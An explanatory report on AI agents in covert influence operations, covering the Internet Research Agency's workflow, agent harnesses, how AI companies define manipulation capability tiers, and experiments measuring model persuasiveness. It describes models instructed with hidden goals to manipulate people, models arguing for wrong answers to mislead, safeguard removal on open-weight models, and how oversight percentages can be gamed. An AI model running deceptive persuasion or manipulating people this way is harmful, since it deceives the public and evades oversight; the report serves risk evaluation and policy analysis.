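# AI Agents in Influence Operations: Demonstrated and Undemonstrated Capabilities

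## What an influence operation consists of and where an AI agent fits in

An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive effort to change the beliefs or behavior of a target audience. Intelligence agencies, hired firms and political groups run these operations, mostly on social media. For years they relied on paid staff writing under false names, with some help from simple automated accounts (bots). Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do the writing. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. In principle, it can also open an account, publish a post, read the replies and decide what to do next.

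Whether an influence operation works is a separate question from how much of it agents can carry out and how long they can run without people steering them. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can make foreign influence campaigns bigger and better, but leaves open whether the campaigns change public opinion.

### Covert influence and open persuasion

Researchers have never settled on one vocabulary. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) lists "disinformation", "information operations" and "influence operations" among the terms that people often use interchangeably, even where their meanings differ. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines influence operations as gathering tactical information about an adversary and spreading propaganda to gain an advantage over it. Schneier on Security's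 *8 Ways to Stay Ahead of Influence Operations* calls this definition "as good as any". It would also cover a state broadcaster that puts its own name on its programs. In the narrower sense, an influence operation deceives people about who is speaking or how many people are speaking.

An influence operation can work without making its audience believe anything new. Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about, according to Jackson and Hendrix's introduction to an interview with two researchers who track them (*Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, 2026).

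"Coordinated inauthentic behavior" is a narrower term used by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy sets two conditions: false identities are central to the network, and its operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or look authentic. An earlier version also required that the network aim mainly at manipulating public debate. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) reflects that older use, presenting the policy as Meta's means of finding and removing "coordinated campaigns that seek to manipulate public debate". The term therefore only partly overlaps with "influence operation". A network of false accounts with a purely commercial aim could now meet Meta's definition, while an influence operation that plants articles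 in newspapers may never use a Meta platform.

Neither concept requires the content to be false. John Kelly, who runs the network-analysis firm Graphika, told the US Senate that a propaganda outfit publishes mostly factual material "so that you're taken seriously", then slips in something wrong at the right moment.

Open advocacy and advertising are also coordinated attempts to change minds, but the audience can find out who is behind them. The U.S. Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who work for foreign principals to register and report their activities, so that the public can judge a message by its source. The advertising version of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* rules prohibits using inauthentic accounts to deceive people about who the advertiser is or about the origin, popularity or purpose of the advertiser's content. An advertisement can still be part of an influence operation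 if the buyer poses as an invented person.

Gleicher (2020), in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, wrote of gray areas between acceptable and deceptive behavior. One hard case is a campaign in which real people post centrally written AI text from their own accounts, which creates a false appearance of independent opinion even though every account is authentic.

### The stages of an operation

The best-documented operation from before language models is probably that of the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in St. Petersburg that posed as Americans online around the 2016 US presidential election. Two documents describe its internal workings. The U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, contains allegations rather than trial findings. The second volume of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active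 Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* often cites the indictment, so the two are not fully independent, but it also draws on data from the platforms and press interviews with former employees.

Analysts divide operations into stages in different ways. Nimmo and Hutchins use ten, starting with acquiring assets such as accounts and email addresses, because an operation generally needs those before it can study anyone on social media. They leave out strategic goals, which investigators can only guess at. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of influence campaigns, also uses ten phases but begins with reconnaissance and designing a narrative. From the operator's side, the work has roughly nine stages, and not every operation goes through all of them.

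1. Choosing a goal and an audience: by May 2014 the agency aimed to spread distrust of the candidates and of the political system, and its staff studied American political groups online while two employees toured nine states to gather intelligence.
2. Obtaining accounts: employees opened hundreds of social media and email accounts under false names.
3. Building personas, the invented identities that accounts keep up: employees wrote everyday posts about baking or music so that an occasional political post would seem to come from an ordinary person.
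4. Producing content: employees wrote to quotas, which for one of them, Ludmila Savchuk, meant five political and ten nonpolitical posts a shift.
5. Distributing it: main accounts published, auxiliary accounts linked to and reposted them, and staff bought advertisements to promote the agency's pages.
6. Replying to people: employees commented in online discussions and, still in character, exchanged private messages with American activists, some of whom they paid to perform tasks at rallies.
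7. Measuring the response: staff tracked audience size, likes, comments and reposts, for whole pages and for single posts.
8. Adapting: reviewers read what the account holders had posted and told them what to change.
9. Replacing what platforms remove: after Twitter suspended the agency's accounts in 2017, the staff carried on with more than 1,000 newer ones until mid-2018, as DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* recounts.

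In practice, the stages overlapped. The agency's Twitter account @TEN_GOP, which posed as the unofficial voice of Tennessee Republicans, had 129,000 followers by July 2017, and senior members of the Trump campaign shared its posts. According to DFRLab's *From Troll Farm to Trump* (2017), @TEN_GOP also had a backup account, which Trump thanked in a tweet that September.

All this took a lot of labor. The agency employed hundreds of people, more than eighty of them on the American project by July 2016. The monthly budget of the wider program, which also targeted Russians and people in other countries, passed $1.25 million that September. Advertising was a small part of the cost, at about $100,000 on Facebook over two years. Most of the effort went into unpaid posts, including about 61,500 on Facebook, 116,000 on Instagram and 10.4 million tweets.

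Olejnik and colleagues write that influence operations used to choose between bots, which were repetitive, brittle and bad at conversation, and human operators, who were plausible but slow and expensive. The agency used both. Some of its accounts posted links to American websites through IFTTT ("if this, then that"), a commercial service that performs a set action whenever a set trigger occurs. DFRLab judged that this let the operators post faster and avoid the mistakes non-native writers make, but that such posts were less likely to engage people than personal ones.

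### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An operator who uses one as a writing aid can get help writing content and perhaps planning, but still has to log in, paste the post, check the replies and give them to the model. An agent automates this loop. The model reads a description of the situation and picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result returns to the model as new text, which it uses to pick the next action.

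The clearest public descriptions of this cycle come from programming. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes it for Codex, the company's coding agent. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives an example in which a user types one sentence asking the agent to fix a bug. The agent might then read several files, run the existing tests, edit the code, test again, correct a style error and test a third time before it hands over the result.

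The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and carries out its actions. According to ByteByteGo, the model reasons at each step, while the harness runs the commands, collects the output, manages permissions and determines when the loop is done. One harness can work with many models. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the Codex harness does not depend on a particular one. A test result therefore applies to the combination of model and harness, and the same model may do better or worse in another harness.

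IO Factory runs much the same loop on a simulated social platform with no real people. Each simulated account sees part of the platform and proposes one action, such as a post, a comment or a follow. The software checks the proposal against the account's permissions and the phase of the campaign, then applies it, which changes what other accounts may see next. A separate component, the manager, receives summaries of the campaign's progress and sends directives to the accounts that work for it, as the reviewers did in St. Petersburg.

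Memory is what the harness stores and later gives back to the model. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time and does not, by itself, remember earlier sessions. The harness has to save notes, earlier posts and the persona's biography, and select the relevant parts for each new step. This is difficult to do well. According to InfoQ, some of the methods Codex uses to manage its limited context came out of bugs that users reported. An influence operation needs memory to keep its personas consistent, so that a persona who mentions having two children in March does not contradict this in June.

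The stages of an operation require different things, so an agent's good performance at one stage is weak evidence about its performance at the others. Writing a post requires only the model. Opening accounts, publishing and replying require tools. Maintaining a persona also requires memory, and measuring results and adapting to them requires receiving those results in a form the model can use.

The model inside the harness may be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its files and run it privately. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for abuse and close accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two cases in which the company closed accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor downloaded copies or cut off access to them, and people who hold the files can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.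 *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, 2026) reports US officials' accounts of recent campaigns that ran on Chinese open models, mostly with the safeguards off.

A helpful-only model is a test version with little or no training to refuse harmful requests. Developers use it to measure capability because they can't judge how well a model writes propaganda if it refuses to write any. The results are closer to what someone might get from a similarly capable open-weight model with its refusals removed than to what a customer would get from the public version.

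### How long a task lasts and how much people direct it

An influence operation can run for years and still depend on human direction every day. Human direction means the decisions people make while the operation runs: goals, targets, changes of plan, approvals and repairs. People who call campaigns "autonomous" tend to confuse how long a campaign runs with how little human direction it needs.

The Internet Research Agency targeted American audiences from 2014 into 2018, and its writers had little say over the goals of their work. Former employees told reporters that they received a daily list of opinions to promote and a stream of "technical tasks" tied to the news, each stating the conclusion commenters should reach. Managers watched the floor by closed-circuit television and penalized people who missed their quotas. In February 2016, the agency circulated an outline of themes instructing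 staff to criticize Hillary Clinton at every opportunity and to spare Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. That September, a reviewer faulted the employee who ran "Secured Borders", a Facebook group about immigration, for publishing too few attacks on Clinton. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who studied the agency's tweets, saw staff switch between left-wing and right-wing accounts from one hour to the next as events required.

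The same organization's automated link posts were the reverse case, brief and undirected. After an employee set the rule, each post took moments and nobody chose it. An agent that received one instruction and then ran an account unsupervised for an afternoon would fit the same description, but it would make far more choices itself.

Suppose a troll farm replaced all its writers with agents and kept its managers. The operation could run for just as long at much lower cost, and agents would write every post, but people would still set the strategy each morning. We could infer very little from its length about what the agents could do alone. Similarly, an account that posts once a day for a year may never face a decision that takes more than a minute. Formal capability scales try to separate how long an operation runs from how independently its agents work and how hard their tasks are, but news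 reports seldom can. The officials who spoke to Frenkel and colleagues described campaigns with "minimal human interaction", which could mean anything from a person who only typed the first instruction to one who picked each week's targets and stepped in whenever an account failed.

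## How levels of capability are defined

AI companies and regulators mostly treat influence operations as a form of "harmful manipulation", the risk that someone uses a model to change beliefs or behavior deceptively and at scale. They agree less on what to measure. Anthropic mainly measures how much of an operation a model can carry out. Google DeepMind measures how strongly a model affects the people who interact with it, so a model could score high on one company's measure and low on the other's.

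### Anthropic's two tiers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, defines two tiers:

- Tier 1: the model can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors.
- Tier 2: the model can run deceptive operations end-to-end (covering every stage, from planning to adapting), with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also show interpersonal abilities, such as building relationships autonomously and exploiting trust, and be able to manipulate a person's beliefs over the long term without that person's awareness.

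Tier 1 concerns labor, so a model could reach it without being persuasive. The system card doesn't list the infrastructure steps, but Anthropic's test included tools for creating and acquiring accounts, posting, and tracking metrics, which give some idea of them.

Tier 2 requires a model to meet both an operational and a psychological requirement, which is why Anthropic could not determine whether Mythos 5.1 reaches it. The helpful-only version scored in the Tier 2 range on a simulated campaign, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate models near the threshold and its targets were Claude models playing social media users. Only tests with people can measure whether a person comes to trust the model or still holds a changed belief afterward.

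The tiers belong to Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to meet legal obligations in California and the European Union. They are not part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. According to Anthropic's summary, the thresholds in that policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

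### What 10% human oversight could mean

The Tier 2 definition in the system card does not specify what the 10% is a percentage of, and this matters a lot.

A campaign can fall well under the limit on the human share of actions even if people make every consequential decision. Suppose a six-week campaign consists of 1,000 actions, such as posts, replies and changes to accounts. Agents take 950 of them and people take 50, so the human share is 5% by count. Of the 50 human actions, 40 are choices of whom to target or changes of plan, and the other ten are repairs to broken accounts. The agents never choose a target or change the plan themselves.

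Counting hours doesn't settle how much of the work people did, because the answer depends on whether we count the time the agent took or the time a person would have needed. Suppose each human action takes half an hour, or 25 hours in all, and each agent action takes one minute, or about 16 hours in all. By that measure, people did most of the work. If we instead count each agent action as the ten minutes a person might have needed for it, the human share falls to 14%. The 25 human hours are also a tiny share of the six weeks.

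| What we count | Human share | Under 10%? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | Yes |
| Calendar time | 25 of 1,008 hours (2.5%) | Yes |
| Working time at actual speeds | 25 of 41 hours (61%) | No |
| Working time, with agents' actions at human speed | 25 of 183 hours (14%) | No |
| Consequential decisions | 40 of 40 (100%) | No |

Action counts are also easy to distort. If the agents in the example doubled their output, the human share would drop to about 2.6%, even though people had given up no control. Conversely, an operator who clicked "approve" on 200 of the 1,000 actions and never changed anything would fail the test, with a human share of 20%. At the Internet Research Agency, the reviewer's complaint that "Secured Borders" was attacking Clinton too little would have counted as one action among thousands of posts.

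The word "oversight" also causes difficulty, because someone who watches a dashboard all day and never intervenes oversees the campaign without directing it.

Consequential decisions are probably the best measure of how independently agents work, but they are also the hardest to count. Analysts have to judge which decisions mattered, sometimes only in hindsight, since one careless reply by an agent can expose a whole network. They also need a record of who made each decision, which outsiders rarely have. The problem hardly arises in Anthropic's simulation, because the model receives an assignment and then runs the campaign itself. It becomes serious when analysts assess whether a real operation meets the Tier 2 standard.

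### Google DeepMind's critical level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines "critical capability levels" as the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody added safeguards. The framework sets these levels without using percentages. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people. The change must also be large enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

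This definition is based on the effect on people, not on accounts, personas or the degree of automation. Google DeepMind (2026), which has also run experiments on manipulation with human participants, ties the level to direct interaction between people and AI. An agent that ran a thousand fake accounts without changing anyone's mind would not reach the level, but a chatbot with no social media account might, if it could talk large numbers of patients out of necessary treatment.

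Google DeepMind labels the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. The company recommends only moderate protection against theft of a model at this level, because it expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself. Version 3.1 of the company's framework also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls "significant but not severe". Google DeepMind set such levels for weapons risks and for models that might evade human control, but not for manipulation. An agent that made ordinary influence operations much cheaper could therefore fall below every level the company has defined.

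### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy under which the company assesses dangerous capabilities, tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion, on a scale from low to critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three and no longer includes persuasion. When OpenAI announced the change in April 2025, it said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would look for violations after releasing a model.

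OpenAI gave a fuller reason in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet the same kinds of legal obligations as Anthropic's compliance framework. Its definition of harmful manipulation explicitly includes influence operations and election interference, but OpenAI argues that many of these risks "are best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing models beforehand. The framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory.

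The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the 2025 change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a "research category", its label for capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Mowshowitz had thought the inclusion of persuasion was one of the best features of the earlier framework, and pointed out that other companies' frameworks lacked it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now both define levels for manipulation, while OpenAI does not.

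OpenAI has a reasonable case for monitoring. A test before release can't show who will use a model or whether anyone will listen, whereas investigators can find a real operation and shut down its accounts. But monitoring is a poor way to measure capability. It starts only after release, covers only OpenAI's own service, and records what particular operators tried, which may be well short of what a more skilled operator could do with the model. And without a defined level of capability, nobody can establish whether an OpenAI model has reached it.

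OpenAI's highest tier for cyberattacks includes a model that can devise and carry out new strategies against well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. One could easily write a similar definition for influence operations. Testing a model against it would be harder, because it is much easier to verify that a break-in succeeded than that someone changed their mind.

### The EU Code of Practice

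The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has drafted a template for companies that follow the Code. According to the template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), companies must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

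The template defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personally tailored messages to distort what people believe or do, when the targets are "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". This covers more than influence operations in one respect, since privately deceiving a single finance minister could qualify. The definition doesn't require the manipulation to be automated or its effect to last for any set time.

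The Code lets each company define its own tiers. METR notes that every risk should have at least one tier beyond what the company's models can already do, which gives the company something to watch for. OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the document the Code requires, yet it has no such tier for manipulation. Companies that follow the Code therefore examine the same risk, but they can mean different things when they report that a model is below their threshold.

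### Researchers' stages of autonomy

Researchers outside the companies have paid more attention to who makes the decisions. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, expected automation to proceed in three stages:

1. Operator-in-the-loop, which Olejnik considered the current stage in 2025: people approve the content, bots carry out scripts, and coordination is centralized.
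2. Semi-autonomous, expected in the near term: agents react to trends and hashtags within set bounds, with no central controller directing each move, while people still choose targets and tactics.
3. Fully autonomous, expected in the medium term: the system keeps improving its own messages and tactics according to what gets a response, and favors the personas that work best.

These stages avoid the problem with percentages. The hypothetical campaign of 1,000 actions would be semi-autonomous no matter how many posts the agents wrote, because people chose the targets.

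The stages are a forecast, however, and Olejnik describes the paper's statements about deployment as "projections about real-world use". In the paper's experiment, four small language models wrote replies to online discussions as invented personas, and one of the four also graded all the replies. No agent opened an account, posted anything or adapted a campaign. The experiment therefore provides evidence only for writing and grading text, although the abstract describes influence operations as possible "end-to-end" on ordinary hardware. Anthropic uses "end-to-end" for a far larger set of tasks. Olejnik argues that the remaining obstacle is the effort of putting the parts together, but the experiment did not test this.

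*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of capability. At the first, people use AI to produce content. At the second, they direct a set of coordinated synthetic personas. At the third, groups of agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The paper warns against confusing coordination with autonomy. A thousand accounts that post in sync may all be following one person's schedule, so the size of a network is a poor indication of how independently its agents work.

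### The five levels in this reference

None of these schemes covers the whole range from a single persuasive message to a strategy that lasts for months. The following sections use five levels. Their ordering is original to this report, and no company or regulator has adopted it.

1. Short-term persuasion: a model changes what someone believes or intends to do in a single message or conversation.
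2. Sustained interaction: a model keeps up a persona, and a relationship with a real person, for days or weeks.
3. Tool use under human direction: agents run accounts, publish and reply, while people choose the targets and change the plan.
4. A whole campaign over weeks with little direction: agents handle every stage, and people rarely step in after setting the goal.
5. Strategy over months without direction: after the first instruction, agents choose what to pursue, revise the plan as politics and platforms change, and repair what breaks.

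Google DeepMind's critical level corresponds to the first two levels. Anthropic's Tier 1 is closest to level 3, although it has no condition about who directs the work. Tier 2 combines level 4 with a demanding form of level 2. It requires long-term manipulation of beliefs, but neither tier requires an agent to revise a strategy for months, which is a different task from keeping one person deceived for that long. The fully autonomous stage in Olejnik's forecast could fit level 4 or level 5, because it has no fixed length.

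A model can reach these levels out of order because, like the stages of an operation, they require different abilities and software. An agent might manage hundreds of accounts competently but write posts that convince nobody, which would put it at level 3 without level 1. It could still be useful to an operation meant only to change what people talk about. Conversely, a chatbot might be highly persuasive but have no way to post anything.

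Even level 5 doesn't strictly depend on the levels below it. A model could choose the targets and revise the plan every week while paid human staff wrote the posts. Levels 4 and 5 are more closely related to each other than to the rest, since the same agent might move from level 4 to level 5 by working for longer without help. But success over six weeks is limited evidence of success over a year, because small mistakes have more time to accumulate and an election or a change in platform rules can make the original plan useless.

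The same underlying model can also appear at different levels, depending on its harness and on whether it is the public or the helpful-only version.

### Four grades of evidence

The evidence that AI agents have reached a given level falls into one of four grades: tested on people, observed in real operations, shown in simulation, or not shown.

In a test on people, researchers give participants messages or conversations produced by a model and compare them with a group that saw something else. If they assign participants at random, they can establish that the model caused a change and measure it. This doesn't show that the same message would work on someone who scrolls past it on a phone, or that an operation could get it in front of that person. Ethics also limits these tests. Researchers can't readily befriend people under false identities and mislead them about politics for months, which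 is close to what Tier 2 describes.

Observing a real operation shows that someone did something on a real platform with real defenses, but it is weaker evidence of how they did it. A model's developer may be able to read an operator's requests but not follow everything that happened to the resulting posts, while a social media company can see the accounts but usually not the instructions behind them. Neither sees the operator's internal discussions, so they often have to guess how much humans directed the work. Because there is no comparison group, it is also hard to attribute a change in opinion to the operation. Investigators can only describe the operations they found, which may have been the more careless ones.

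In a simulation, researchers have a complete log, can repeat the same campaign many times, and know exactly when a person intervened, so a good simulation can be better evidence of independent work than a real operation is. But it can't show that real people would respond as the simulated targets do, or that a real platform would be as easy to deal with as the simulated one. A poor result isn't conclusive either. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound, because a better harness may get more out of the same model.

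Evidence from different grades can't simply be combined. If one model persuades people in a laboratory conversation and another completes a simulated campaign, these results don't show that an agent could run a persuasive campaign. No one would have tested whether a model that persuades attentive participants can also persuade strangers in their social media feeds.

"Not shown" means that no public test or observation supports the claim. Perhaps nobody has tried, the only tests were too short, or an operation succeeded and stayed hidden. If researchers ran a proper test and the agents failed, that failure is a finding and belongs under the kind of test that produced it.

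## Persuasion in a single message or conversation

Short-term persuasion, the first of the five levels, has the best evidence, partly because researchers can test it on thousands of people within weeks. More than 100,000 people have taken part in the main randomized experiments. A roughly ten-minute conversation with a recent language model typically moves participants' opinions by 2 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, but most of that effect disappears within months. In text, the newest models tested persuade better than human experts.

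### How researchers measure persuasion

Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them either to a conversation with a model that argues for the statement or to a control group. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in points.

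Suppose 2,000 people rate the statement "Britain should ban gambling advertisements" and are randomly assigned to two groups of 1,000. One group talks to the persuasive model, and the control group chats with a model about gardening. Both groups start with an average of 45. The first group finishes at 56 and the control group at 47, so the effect is 56 − 47 = 9 points. Without the control group, we would have attributed 11 points to the model, including two that had some other cause, such as people thinking harder about the question the second time. Because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, a gap this large between groups this big almost certainly comes from the conversation.

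A 9-point effect is an average shift in opinion, not the percentage of people who changed sides. In a study of 1,000 people, all of them might have moved by 9 points, or 100 might have moved by 90 and the rest not at all. Researchers have to count separately how many people crossed from opposition to support.

Published figures are also hard to compare. Some papers report changes in odds instead of points, and an 81% increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance only to about 64%. Control groups differ too. The same model will look more persuasive if the control group chatted about gardening than if it read a one-sided leaflet.

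### Single messages and whole conversations

Influence operations mostly publish one-way messages such as posts, comments and articles, and models can persuade in this format. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 people that reading messages by openly available models changed attitudes, even on polarized policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax.

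Conversation seems to persuade people more than a single message does. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments so far, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking to a model. In the version of the paper accepted by *Science*, the message had an effect of 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models had effects 2.9 and 3.6 points larger. A written message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, provided people read it.

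*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. But detecting a difference of three points requires large groups, so the Hackenburg estimate is probably more reliable.

The conversations in the Hackenburg experiments lasted between two and ten exchanges. For each one, the researchers instructed the model to use one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random. Of the unmodified models in the last round, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the largest effect, 11.8 points, followed by GPT-4.5 (10.5), Grok-3 (9.1) and an older version of GPT-4o (8.6). The researchers also estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

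Many of these issues were policies that people may seldom think about, so candidates in a national election are a harder test. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for one of the leading candidates in the United States, Canada or Poland in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). The American experiment took place two months before the 2024 election and had more than 2,300 participants. According to AIhub, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that the shift in the American experiment was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign ads.

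The effects were larger in the other two countries, where about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles took part. Supporters of the opposing side moved by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Rand estimated that about one in ten respondents in those countries switched when asked how they would vote that day. They answered right after the conversation and may have voted differently at the polls.

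Google DeepMind's researchers asked participants to act on their opinions as well as state them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with tasks about public policy, investments and health supplements. The researchers split participants about equally among three conditions:

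- One-sided information cards, with no model.
- A model with a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear.
- A model with a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

On public policy, both versions of the model beat the cards at changing beliefs and at getting people to agree to sign a petition, but donations did not differ significantly. The model did best in the investment task. It did worst on health, where participants found it repetitive and the cards were unusually effective. When instructed not to deceive, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief about a supplement.

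The cards were already biased, so these results measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading and understate the model's total effect. The results also differed significantly between countries in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States. Most persuasion experiments use British or American participants, so their results may not hold for the audiences that many influence operations target. Akbulut and colleagues studied only a model that manipulates the person it is talking to, and did not assess models as tools for producing a campaign's content.

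### Models against human persuaders

Earlier comparisons conflict on whether language models or people persuade better, which matters to an operator considering replacing paid writers with agents. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some studies favored models and others favored people, and that the context of each study explained much of the variation. Some studies also compared models and people under unequal conditions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every model was more persuasive than a human advocate on immigration, but the human appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words in reply to the participant.

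*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had 900 people debate online for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4, on a randomly assigned topic and side. In half the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher (plausible range 26% to 161%) when debating GPT-4 with this information than when debating a human without it. Without the information, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a person.

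The participants had to argue for an assigned side, and people tend to become more convinced of a position when they defend it. On average, they ended up closer to their assigned side in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal information about them. GPT-4 with personal information, the strongest persuader in the experiment, therefore overcame a tendency that may not exist in people who only read replies.

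In most early comparisons, the human persuaders had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered human persuaders bonuses for success. The 888 quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

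Claude was better than paid human persuaders at both helping and misleading people. People who worked alone answered 70% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answers and to 78% when humans did. It fell to 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answers and to 62% when humans did. DeepSeek v3, which the researchers tested later, was significantly better than humans only at misleading people.

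Claude started the quiz about 13 points ahead of the humans in how often people followed its advice, but its lead shrank by about one point per question. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude, they followed its later advice 60% of the time instead of 73%. Rejecting a wrong answer from a human persuader made no such difference. An agent that people catch in a false claim may therefore be less persuasive for the rest of the conversation, at least where the facts are easy to settle, as they are in a quiz but in few political arguments.

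*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders so far. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026, with 6,923 people as the audience, and the models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional fundraisers from a British canvassing firm, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

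| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Models' lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the models and see what a model would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive. No individual human had an estimated effect as high as the models' average. Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the different kinds of human persuaders.

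The models also did better than the canvassers when money was involved. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The stakes were small, and the result doesn't establish that a model could change a vote.

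The humans had to type every message from scratch because the researchers had disabled pasting to keep out AI-generated text. Troll farm staff can paste prepared arguments, so the gap between a model and a paid writer with good talking points may be smaller than the one in the table.

### What makes a model persuasive

The 2025 Hackenburg experiments remain the best source on why some models persuade better than others, because the researchers varied each factor separately. The table gives the effect of each change and the level it started from.

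| Change | Added effect (points) | Starting level (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Persuasion scoring of replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Persuasion scoring of replies, companies' own models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

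Persuasiveness increases slowly with **model size**. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion, across models whose computing power varied by a factor of more than 10,000. The pattern was clearest among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Size was a poor predictor among companies' own models, where Grok-3 was probably the largest but was less persuasive than GPT-4o.

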